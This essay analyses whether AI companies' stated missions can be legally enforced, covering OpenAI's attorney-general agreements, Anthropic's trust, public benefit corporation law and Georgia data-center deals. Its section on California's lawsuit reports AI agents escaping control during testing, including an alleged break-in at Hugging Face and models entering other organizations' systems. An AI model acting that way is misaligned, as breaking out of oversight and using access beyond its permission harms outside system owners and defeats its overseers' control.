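Sutskever's company could still have commercial aims even though it has no sales. Its investors own shares they can hope to sell at a profit, and Nvidia can expect it to buy chips. If the company starts selling a model that falls short of superintelligence, it will depart from its founding plan, but Sutskever has already given a reason for doing so that has nothing to do with money. He said in a November 2025 interview that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, so that the world could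 get used to it.

### Quiet compromises

Outsiders see only some of these decisions, and companies choose many of the ones that become public. Suppose two companies each face 20 conflicts between mission and revenue in a year. One gives up revenue in eight of them and the other in two. If each company announces only the two most admirable cases in which it gave up revenue, their public records look the same.

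Compromises usually come out by accident. Ebrahim found the missing safety language by reading a tax return, and reporters discovered that OpenAI's safety team had never received the compute it was promised. Kolter's testimony shows that companies also keep some refusals private, perhaps because they would rather not tell customers that a model needed more work. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has delayed or stopped a model. A full list of the committee's decisions, including releases it approved despite objections, would be more useful than selected examples.

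A company can also profit from a reputation for safety. Businesses may prefer a careful supplier, and researchers may accept lower pay to work for one. Suppose such a reputation adds $20 billion to what Anthropic will eventually earn. If breaking a promise would destroy that reputation, managers who cared only about profit would keep the promise only as long as doing so cost less than $20 billion. Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract and dropped a pledge that could have stopped its main business, which is roughly what such managers would have done.

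A sincere company with a limited willingness to sacrifice revenue for its mission might act exactly like a company that makes sacrifices only to protect its reputation. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to find a sacrifice larger than the reputation was worth, or one that the company never expected anyone to hear about.

### How strong the evidence is for each company

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, and it suggests that the company's mission affects its decisions, within limits. Anthropic accepted a real risk in the Pentagon dispute and probably gave up revenue on Mythos. An observer who started with even odds should now think it more likely than not that the company would accept some loss for its principles. The February change is good reason to doubt that it would stop building while competitors continued.

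The evidence modestly suggests that OpenAI put revenue ahead of its mission when the two conflicted. The strongest evidence is the end of the profit cap and the compute that the safety team did not receive. The two formal delays are the best evidence against this view, and knowing how long they lasted could change this assessment considerably.

Meta's conduct fits a commercial aim fairly easily, but there is only one case to judge it by. Google DeepMind's reversal of its ban on military work could reflect a changed view of national security as easily as a wish for contracts. xAI never had such a ban. Safe Superintelligence has kept to its plan so far, while investors have been willing to fund it. The first test of that commitment will come when it has a model that customers want to buy.

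## Who can enforce a company's stated mission

If Safe Superintelligence started selling an ordinary chatbot, its investors might complain, but the public could not take it to court. The same is true of most companies that promise to benefit humanity. Very few people can sue them for breaking that promise, and who can sue depends on whether the company is a charity, a public benefit corporation or an ordinary company.

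### Charities

A charity has no shareholders. Its money must serve its stated purpose, and its directors owe their duties to that purpose. The people a charity serves are usually too many and too scattered to monitor it, so the law gives that job mainly to the state attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI began as one of these nonprofits in 2015, and its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", so an attorney general elected by a state of about a million people represents people worldwide.

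Donors and beneficiaries can usually sue only if they have a special interest, such as a right the donor kept in the terms of a gift. Without this limit, anyone who disliked how a museum spent its money could take it to court. But an attorney general has other priorities, a limited staff and voters to consider. The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for the state's economy, which gives any elected official a reason to avoid a conflict with it.

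### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the business side of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets the main terms:

- The charter must name one or more specific public benefits.
- Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the named benefits.
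- At least every two years, the company must tell its stockholders what objectives the board has set for the benefits, how it measures progress and how well it has done.
- Only stockholders can sue over the balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

If OpenAI sells shares to the public, the ownership threshold for suing will fall from 2% of the company to $2 million of shares. At OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. Few holders other than the nonprofit and Microsoft could meet the 2% threshold alone. The $2 million threshold has applied to Anthropic's stockholders since November 2026. In most such suits, the plaintiff must have owned stock when the company made the decision,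 so a critic usually can't buy shares after a bad decision and then sue over it.

Stockholders who get into court will still find it hard to win. A director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Suppose a board reads a report that a new model could help criminals, debates it for an afternoon, and releases the model because it expects $3 billion in revenue. A stockholder who sued because the board gave too little weight to the public would almost certainly lose, since some sensible people would have approved the release. Directors also owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help.

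Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in corporate disputes, applied this protection in July 2026. MPower Financing, a student lender and PBC, was running short of cash, and a committee of its directors accepted financing that let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that directors must get the highest price they reasonably can when control of a company changes hands. The court held that this rule does not apply to a PBC because it conflicts with the duty to balance (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). It dismissed the case without a trial.

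The plaintiffs in that case wanted more money, and the law protected the directors. It would probably protect directors equally well against a stockholder who wanted more attention to the mission, although the court did not have to consider such a claim. PBC status lets directors give up profit for a public benefit but rarely requires them to. The subchapter also requires no special majority to remove the benefit from the charter, so the board and the holders of a majority of votes can generally remove it by an ordinary charter amendment.

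### Ordinary companies

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary companies. Greco and Guarnera note that under Delaware law, directors of such a company must try to maximize its long-term value for the stockholders, and may consider other people's interests "only instrumentally to advance that end". The court took part of this rule from a 2024 case about Meta.

Meta stockholders have no legal claim if they think Zuckerberg has forgotten about "personal superintelligence for everyone." They could in principle bring a claim that he is wasting the company's money on superintelligence, but courts rarely second-guess business decisions, and Meta can say that it expects superintelligence to be profitable.

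| Legal form | Examples | Who can sue over the mission | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | OpenAI Foundation | The attorney general; occasionally a donor | Directors used assets for another purpose or neglected their duties |
| Public benefit corporation | OpenAI Group, Anthropic | Stockholders above the threshold | Directors were uninformed, conflicted or beyond reason |
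| Ordinary company | Alphabet, Meta | Nobody | No claim exists |

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI includes both a charity and a PBC. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI had planned to end this control. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024, hired an investment bank to advise her, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. In late October 2025, Jennings and Bonta announced that they would not object to the restructuring, in return for similar commitments to each. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes these commitments as ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" and that charitable assets serve their intended purpose.

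OpenAI's for-profit company must have the same mission as its nonprofit, as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI had dropped references to safety from the mission stated in its tax return, but the return is not the legal text. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, so the attorneys general can probably still rely on some mention of safety.

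OpenAI's strongest commitment covers decisions about safety and security, on which its directors must consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests. This reverses the usual rule for a public benefit corporation. If a delay for safety would cost $5 billion, OpenAI's directors must ignore that cost, while Anthropic's may weigh it against the danger. But the agreement does not define a safety or security issue. If OpenAI's managers shortened a model's testing by two weeks to beat a competitor to market, they might describe that as scheduling, and the directors could then consider the money.

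The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit may halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in that mission.

| Commitment | What can be checked | What depends on undefined words or private judgment |
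|---|---|---|
| Same mission for nonprofit and company | The wording of both charters | What the mission requires |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Whether the charter contains the rule | What counts as "safety and security issues" |
| Committee can halt releases | Whether it has the power | When a danger justifies using it |
| Yearly public report | Whether OpenAI publishes one | What counts as "progress toward its mission" |
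| 21 days' notice of a change in mission | The date of the notice, by the attorney general | Very little |
| A second director on the nonprofit board only | The members of both boards | Very little |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | Little, because the contract is private | What the nonprofit "reasonably" needs |
| Majority of independent directors | Directors' jobs and known investments | Which ties could compromise their judgment |

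Some commitments also give the nonprofit less control than they appear to. Only the nonprofit may appoint the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that the nonprofit shares the power to remove them. California Attorney General Bonta is entitled to notice of a change in mission but cannot veto it. He could hire experts to study the change at the nonprofit's expense, but would probably have to go to court to stop it.

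The San Francisco Superior Court handles disputes under the California agreement. The agreement sets no fines for a breach, and neither side can end it alone. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given his office accurate information, and he reserved all other rights. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement can write to the attorney general but is not a party to it.

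### The first year

Not For Private Gain, the group of lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, checked 20 commitments in September 2026. They rated OpenAI's compliance as follows:

| Assessment | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 |
| To be determined | 2 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |

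The group had strong reason to look for a clear breach and did not report one, which counts in OpenAI's favor. But it could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. For most of the commitments it presumed OpenAI was meeting, it had seen no sign of a breach but had little way to look for one. For example, nobody outside the meetings between OpenAI's leaders and the attorneys general knows how often they take place or what is discussed.

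One of the three potential breaches is of the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's security incidents as a reason to doubt its compliance. The incidents are weak evidence of a breach, because directors could consider only the mission and still make a bad decision. Minutes of the board's discussions would be better evidence, but OpenAI has not published them.

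The group had a stronger case on resources. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, and there was no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit is supposed to be able to stop a release.

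The third potential breach concerns independent directors. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company passes a narrow test of independence. But the group found that most directors had business ties to OpenAI or investments in the industry. The board decides for itself whether such ties matter.

OpenAI also has to publish its 2018 charter, which sets out its principles for pursuing the mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This might be the largest sacrifice OpenAI has offered to make. The promise might also apply fairly soon, since Altman expects to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Not For Private Gain asked what OpenAI has done to prepare. OpenAI would decide whether a competitor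 was close enough and shared its values, so it could easily conclude that none qualified.

### A new director and a missing report

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has advised the US government, joined the nonprofit's board. He does not sit on the company's board, and neither does Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the commitment to have two such directors within a year, but calls this the "bare minimum", done "at the last minute".

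The appointment came seven weeks before the deadline, so "at the last minute" is an exaggeration. The critics' other objection is stronger. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, so when the nonprofit supervises the company, most of its directors are supervising themselves. The two states' terms also differ slightly. Delaware required two directors who were not on the company's board, and the nonprofit now has two. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, in addition to the committee's chair. If "current" meant already serving in October 2025, Christiano would not count, but even the critics do not read it that way.

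The report card also criticizes directors' personal investments. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Altman had stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A director who makes money when OpenAI buys chips has a personal reason to approve the purchase, even if it serves neither the mission nor OpenAI's profits. These investments don't prove that any contract was bad.

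The agreement calls for OpenAI to report publicly on the progress of its mission "at least annually" but sets no exact date. OpenAI had not published a report by early September 2026, and none seems to have appeared since, although the restructuring was a year old on October 28. The wording most naturally means within a year, but OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026.

The agreement also leaves the contents to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain asked for eight topics, including how directors deal with divided loyalties and whether selling shares to the public would weaken the nonprofit's control. Answers would help people judge the nonprofit's supervision, but would provide little evidence of whether AGI was benefiting humanity. A better model is the statement that the Delaware Code requires every PBC to give its stockholders. It must include the board's objectives, the standards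 it uses to measure them, factual results and an assessment. OpenAI's board could still choose easy objectives, but readers would be able to see them. Under current law, OpenAI's company has until October 2027 to produce its first statement and does not have to make it public.

### OpenAI's defense of its structure

OpenAI's *Our structure* says that most directors serve on both boards so that the mission and commercial success "advance together" and the company avoids "fragmented governance". Two boards with different members might block each other during an emergency, and a nonprofit director who never attended company meetings might know too little to supervise the company. Kolter attends those meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can learn what he needs to know without owing a duty to investors. If this works for him, it could presumably work for other directors.

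OpenAI also points out that the nonprofit's large stake in the company lets it benefit when the company does well. That stake can bring in more money for charitable work, but it also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to approve a risky release. The rule that safety decisions must be based only on the mission is supposed to remove that temptation.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a more recent response to criticism. In November 2026 the company began admitting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. It announced rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The program lets outsiders examine safety work from inside the company, which the agreement does not. But OpenAI set up the program itself, so the assessors may have less power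 to demand answers than an attorney general with a subpoena.

### California's lawsuit

OpenAI announced the assessments on November 16, 2026, the same day that California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company. The suit followed a July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI had promised in the 2025 agreement to put its mission first in safety decisions, but the first two legal claims in Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* would also apply to a company with no mission.

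One claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The other claim is public nuisance, meaning interference with a right that a community shares. Bonta argues that unsafe AI testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. Courts have traditionally applied public nuisance to things like blocked roads and polluted water, so a court may be more cautious about this much newer use.

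According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. These numbers could become important evidence because a judge can compare them with OpenAI's public statements without deciding what benefits humanity.

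The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. For illustration, it would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, and $50 billion if it instead counted ten million people who saw a misleading statement. The court orders may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

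*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's and Meta's models had entered other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI also said that it had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that it is unusually dangerous, but a weaker answer to the charge that it misled people about its precautions, which would be unlawful even if its competitors did the same.

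### Musk v. OpenAI

Before California sued, Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. In August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and others in federal court in California. He claimed they had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit he had funded for the public's benefit into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. By then Musk owned a competitor, xAI, which gave him a commercial reason to sue. That motive illustrates why the law is wary of letting private people enforce a charity's purpose, though it has no bearing on whether his claims were true.

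Musk lost on May 18, 2026, when the verdict was that he had brought his claims too late. A statute of limitations gives a plaintiff a fixed number of years to sue, usually counted from when they knew or should have known what had happened. OpenAI had openly created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, five years before the suit. A late claim fails even if it is otherwise correct, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

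A vague mission makes this kind of defeat more likely. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that a for-profit subsidiary was only a way to pay for AGI that would benefit humanity, and that nobody could yet show otherwise. By the time the business was large enough to make his complaint more convincing, the deadline for suing had become a problem. If OpenAI had promised never to take money from investors, Musk would have known exactly when it broke the promise.

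Musk said he would appeal. If an appeals court finds that he sued in time, the likely result is another trial, because there is no finding about the mission for the court to review. The verdict does not prevent the attorneys general, who were not parties, from bringing their own case. The trial did make some evidence public, including records of Altman's investments and Kolter's account of the two delays his committee had requested.

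### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023, rather than a parent charity to protect its mission. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors, so investors can't choose a board that cares only about the share price. Investors can still vote down individual decisions if their shares carry enough votes.

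When Anthropic went public, its founders left other shareholders little power to enforce its mission by voting. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything except the trust's directors, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The founders lose this control once fewer than three of them have been in the holding company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not reduce their votes.

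This arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to give up profit. The founders could delay a model that would earn billions, and angry shareholders could not outvote them or replace the board. The pledges also reduce the founders' personal interest in the share price, though the 20% they keep is still a large fortune. But shareholders would be equally unable to stop the founders if they changed their minds about the mission. The arrangement gives the founders more power, which worries Hendrycks and other critics of Anthropic.

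The trust could check the founders because its trustees choose most of the board. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, and the parties who could enforce it were the company itself and certain long-standing groups of stockholders. Neither provision would help an outsider who thought the trustees had become too friendly with the founders. California has a signed agreement with OpenAI that covers OpenAI's mission, but Anthropic has announced no similar agreement with any attorney general.

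### Whether legal form changes what companies do

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, law professor Lévesque (2026) compares three companies with different legal forms. Google belongs to an ordinary company. OpenAI moved from a nonprofit to a business with capped profits and then to a public benefit corporation (PBC), while Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. Lévesque concludes that they all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favor of money, which suggests that legal form does not greatly change how they behave under pressure.

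Lévesque's explanation is the cost of AI. A company that needs investors' money every year to pay for data centers has to satisfy those investors, whatever its charter or legal form. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The conclusion is too broad, given that Anthropic accepted a serious commercial risk when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The comparison also can't easily separate the effect of legal form from that of other differences. The companies chose their own legal forms, so a difference in behavior could come from the founders' values. If the companies behave alike, competition may be suppressing an effect that legal form would have in a less competitive industry.

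OpenAI's two delays are better evidence that legal form can matter, because an ordinary company would be less likely to have a committee that can halt a release. But an ordinary company's managers might have delayed the same models without such a committee. Lévesque is probably right that legal form has had less effect than the companies' grand descriptions of it suggest.

### Detailed charters or broad purposes

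Vague wording weakens almost every method of enforcement. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to name a "specific" public benefit, but Anthropic's charter, as quoted by Lévesque, names responsible work on advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, which few AI business plans would clearly violate.

Some critics therefore want companies to make more detailed commitments. Ebrahim's complaint about OpenAI's missing safety language suggests this, and Not For Private Gain calls for the company to disclose which decisions it classifies as safety and security. The Delaware Code already allows a PBC's charter to require more frequent reports, public reports, an outside standard and outside certification. A charter could, for example, reserve at least 10% of the company's compute for safety research and have an independent auditor publish the figure every year. If the figure were 6% one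 year, a stockholder could prove the breach much more easily than a poor balance between profit and humanity.

Directors have good reasons to resist such details. OpenAI's founders originally wanted to share their plans openly. If they had written a duty to publish every model into the charter in 2015, the company would now have to either publish models that could help hackers or break its charter. A fixed share of compute for safety research might also become a poor measure if researchers found a way to make models safe with less compute, or if managers relabeled ordinary product testing as safety research. Like the contracts Grossman and Hart studied, even a very long charter would leave some decisions to whoever is in control.

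The history of the March of Dimes suggests that an organization with a narrower purpose can still change it. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity in 1938 to fight polio. After a vaccine brought the disease under control in the 1950s, it turned to preventing birth defects. The original purpose was clear enough for people to know that the work was nearly done, so they could see why the charity had changed it. Courts can also approve a new purpose for a charity if the old one becomes impossible or pointless.

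An AI company could keep a broad purpose in its charter and have its board publish narrower objectives under it. Each objective would need a deadline and someone outside the company to judge whether it was met, and the board could change an objective if it publicly explained why. OpenAI could do this in its yearly report without amending its charter or asking for either attorney general's permission. The attorneys general already get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's mission, and they could ask for the same notice before the board drops an objective.

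## What governments and host communities can hold a project to

Attorneys general can act on a company's charter, but most officials who deal with a builder have no say over its mission. They decide whether it gets a permit, a power line or a tax break, and builders often cite their missions when they ask for these. But if a campus really is a step toward superintelligence, it should get the scrutiny that governments give to hazardous research, and if it is an ordinary cloud business, it has no better claim than a warehouse to emergency permits, special subsidies or national-security treatment.

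### Hazardous research or ordinary business

The comparison with hazardous research comes partly from the builders. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the United States, a company needs a federal license to run a nuclear reactor, and a laboratory that keeps anthrax must register with the federal government and admit inspectors. A data center usually needs building, air and water permits, which don't depend on what model the company will train there.

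Builders can reasonably reply that the danger comes from the model, not the building. A company could train the same model on rented chips in another state, so regulators should examine the model wherever it is trained. But this argument weakens the builders' case for special treatment. If the work done on the chips is irrelevant to whether a campus should get a permit, it is also no reason to issue the permit early.

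A builder could also say that its campus serves both purposes, because selling AI services now pays for developing AGI later. This is probably true of most builders. Officials could then ask how much of the campus serves each purpose and limit any special treatment to the part that justifies it.

Governments also subsidize ordinary businesses, such as car factories and warehouses. In 2024 X Corp., Musk's social media company, got a tax break from Fulton County, Georgia, to expand a data center in Atlanta for training AI. 11Alive reported that the $700 million project would create no new jobs and keep 24 existing ones. The company argued that running its equipment in Atlanta would cost 21% more than in Oregon. County officials could check that figure, unlike a claim about humanity's future.

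### The reasons builders give when they ask for help

OpenAI made a national argument for government support in a policy paper it published the week before Stargate launched. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500B in US AI infrastructure* (2025), OpenAI estimated that investors around the world had set aside about $175 billion for AI projects, and warned that any of this money the United States failed to attract would go to projects backed by China. At the launch, President Trump said he would use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity.

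In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers. A project can qualify by committing at least $500 million or by adding more than 100 MW of electricity demand. The order gives American leadership in AI as the reason for the faster permits, but a builder doesn't have to show that its campus contributes to that leadership, so a campus for generating advertisements could qualify as easily as an equally large one for frontier research.

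The same arguments appear in local announcements. In July 2026 OpenAI announced Project Camellia, a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, near Savannah. Most of OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) is about electricity bills, water and jobs. Toward the end, it adds that AI can speed up science and medicine and that building in the United States "strengthens domestic industry". A county can't write these last two claims into a lease, even if they are true.

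A project's stated mission is usually irrelevant once a dispute reaches court. In May 2026 the NAACP and environmental groups asked a judge to stop Musk's xAI from running dozens of gas turbines without permits at a data center project near Memphis. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026), one issue was whether a turbine more than 100 feet long counts as a "mobile" source of power, which federal rules treat differently from a stationary one. xAI's stated goal of understanding the universe does not affect the answer.

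### Foxconn and payment by result

A local agreement can make a company's promises binding. It typically sets an amount of investment, a number of jobs and a deadline, and the government gives the company a tax break or a grant in return. The government can protect itself by providing the benefit only after the company delivers, or by requiring the company to repay some of it if the company falls short.

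Some Georgia agreements use a formula to set how much a company repays if it misses its goals. SCDA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), between the development authority of Stephens County and the battery recycler SungEel, sets goals for jobs and investment and includes a "shortfall percentage" for jobs. Under a clause of this kind, repayment typically depends on the size of the shortfall, regardless of why the company missed the goal or what it intended. For example, a company that promised 400 jobs and created 300 has a 25% shortfall, so if it saved $10 million in taxes that year, it repays $2.5 million.

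Wisconsin's deal with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn showed the strength and limits of paying only for results. In 2017 Trump and Foxconn announced a $10 billion factory in the state with 13,000 jobs. Wisconsin offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits, or about $219,000 per job, but would pay them only as Foxconn hired and built. Foxconn needed at least 260 qualifying jobs to receive any credits for 2018, but the state counted 113 and paid nothing. In 2021 Foxconn cut its plans to $672 million and 1,500 jobs, according to SiliconANGLE. Wisconsin reduced its offer to $80 million, about $53,000 per job.

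The state therefore lost little on the credits, even though Foxconn dropped more than 90% of the investment. The village of Mount Pleasant and Racine County had less protection because they borrowed to buy land and build roads and water mains before the factory existed. Some residents lost their homes. The village did have one good clause, in which Foxconn guaranteed that its property would be worth at least $1.4 billion for tax purposes from 2023, whatever it had built by then. Microsoft later bought much of the land for its Fairwater campus, which can use the roads and water mains, but nobody could have counted on that in 2017.

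### What OpenAI signed in Georgia

OpenAI's Georgia campus is a useful test because reporters obtained many of the documents. The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) draws on more than 150 pages of records.

The main document is a 26-page memorandum between the county's development authority and a Delaware affiliate of OpenAI. The table compares OpenAI's announcements with what it signed or filed.

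| What OpenAI announced | What it signed or filed | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion of investment | $4 billion in each of five phases, from 2028 to 2034 | The development authority |
| 400 permanent jobs, growing to 1,000 | 80 jobs in each phase, or 400 in all | The development authority |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars in taxes | Half the usual property tax for 15 years, at 2026 rates | The county and its schools |
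| No rise in residents' electricity rates | A contract with Georgia Power that the public can't read | The state's utility regulator |
| Minimal water use | A state filing that projects 30,000 gallons a day | Anyone with the meter readings |
| $80 million for the community | Nothing in the memorandum | Nobody, until a further agreement exists |
| A yearly public audit | A public pledge, with details to follow | Readers of the audit |

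The $20 billion investment threshold is low for a campus of this size. OpenAI contracted for 3.2 GW, which would cost about $96 billion, including chips, at Epoch AI's average of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. If chips count toward the threshold, OpenAI could meet its commitment with roughly 0.7 GW. eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center* (2026) describes the $20 billion as the sum that qualifies for the incentives, and cites a Bloomberg report that the full cost could exceed $30 billion. That estimate presumably leaves out most of the chips.

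The jobs must pay an average of $80,000, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026) reports that workers employed by contractors count and that the agreement doesn't require health insurance or pensions. The authority expects OpenAI to pay about $870 million in taxes over the 15 years. Since that is half the usual rate, the discount is worth about the same, or $2.2 million for each of the 400 jobs. Wisconsin's first offer to Foxconn was a tenth of that per job. The comparison suggests that jobs are a poor reason to want a data center, though it is a little unfair to Georgia, because a data center brings a county far more taxable property than jobs and Wisconsin was offering cash.

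Neither newspaper's account of the memorandum mentions what OpenAI would have to repay if it missed the thresholds. The county is protected in a different way, because much of OpenAI's money arrived before construction began. Mount Pleasant, by contrast, spent its own money before Foxconn built anything. Effingham County's development authority received about $350 million for the land, according to The Current GA's *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026), enough to run the county government for four years. The authority also has to take back legal title to the land before the tax discount can apply.

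### The power contract and the promised audit

OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the power lines and other equipment that its campus needs. The Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, approved the contract in late August 2026. Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward* reports that Georgia Power had "entirely redacted" the public version as a trade secret. Residents can't read the terms themselves, so they have to rely on the five commissioners. One of them, Peter Hubbard, compared the protections for residents to a promissory note that a later commission has to be willing to enforce. Hubbard also looked at whether OpenAI had put up enough collateral to cover Georgia Power's costs if the project ended early. The collateral matters because OpenAI has already given up or paused several other sites.

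The contract lets Georgia Power cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 MW when the grid is under strain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution explains that OpenAI can accept this because it will use the site mostly to train models, and it can pause training more easily than a service that customers are using. So training new models, which is the riskier activity from a safety regulator's point of view, makes the campus easier for the grid to accommodate. The term also gives OpenAI a reason to keep training there, since interruptions would be more disruptive if paying customers relied on those chips, but it doesn't prohibit OpenAI from using the site to serve them.

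OpenAI has said that an independent accounting firm will check every year whether it has kept its commitments, and that it will publish the results. According to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026), OpenAI will pay for the auditor. That alone doesn't discredit the audit, since companies also pay their financial auditors, but financial auditors work to standards that their clients didn't write. An auditor can check a figure of 30,000 gallons a day against a water meter, but "minimal" use is a matter of opinion, and benefits to "local priorities" could be almost anything. OpenAI said it would put its promises into a Georgia Community Compact with "clear accountability measures", and the audit's usefulness will depend largely on how precisely that document is worded.

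The $80 million OpenAI offered in community grants shows why the wording matters. According to The Current GA, the company first offered $20 million and quadrupled the sum shortly before the vote, but the memorandum doesn't include it. The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority's *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment* (2026) has the same weakness. It gives figures for investment and jobs but lists "long-term investment in local infrastructure" and internships without amounts or dates.

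### Zoning, secrecy and the local votes of November 2026

A county has the most bargaining power when a builder needs something from it. Effingham County gave up much of that power before OpenAI contacted it. In January 2025 its commissioners approved a list of permitted uses that allowed data centers on light industrial land, and in April they allowed them on heavy industrial land too, according to the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*. OpenAI therefore didn't need a rezoning, which would have given the commissioners a chance to attach conditions.

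Other places got more. Coweta County, also in Georgia, approved a data center called Project Sail with 17 conditions. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Coweta County approves massive 'Project Sail' data center* reports that the developer must build roundabouts, and must restore the land if the site stops operating for 12 months in a row. Saline Township, Michigan, at first refused to rezone farmland for one of the Stargate campuses. The developer sued, since Michigan doesn't let towns ban a lawful land use for which there is a demonstrated need. A township can therefore bargain over a project's terms but may not be able to refuse it. The two sides settled, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that the township got $10 million, protection for its water and a fund for eventually dismantling the site, but also had to approve a tax break.

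Secrecy further weakened the bargaining position of Effingham's residents. OpenAI required the development authority to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the authority approved the tax discount on July 21, the evening before the public announcement. The authority's chief executive, Brandt Herndon, said about three-quarters of the companies it deals with ask for such agreements, often to keep land prices from rising. That is a reasonable motive for a buyer, but the agreement meant that nobody outside the talks could suggest better terms while OpenAI still needed the authority's approval.

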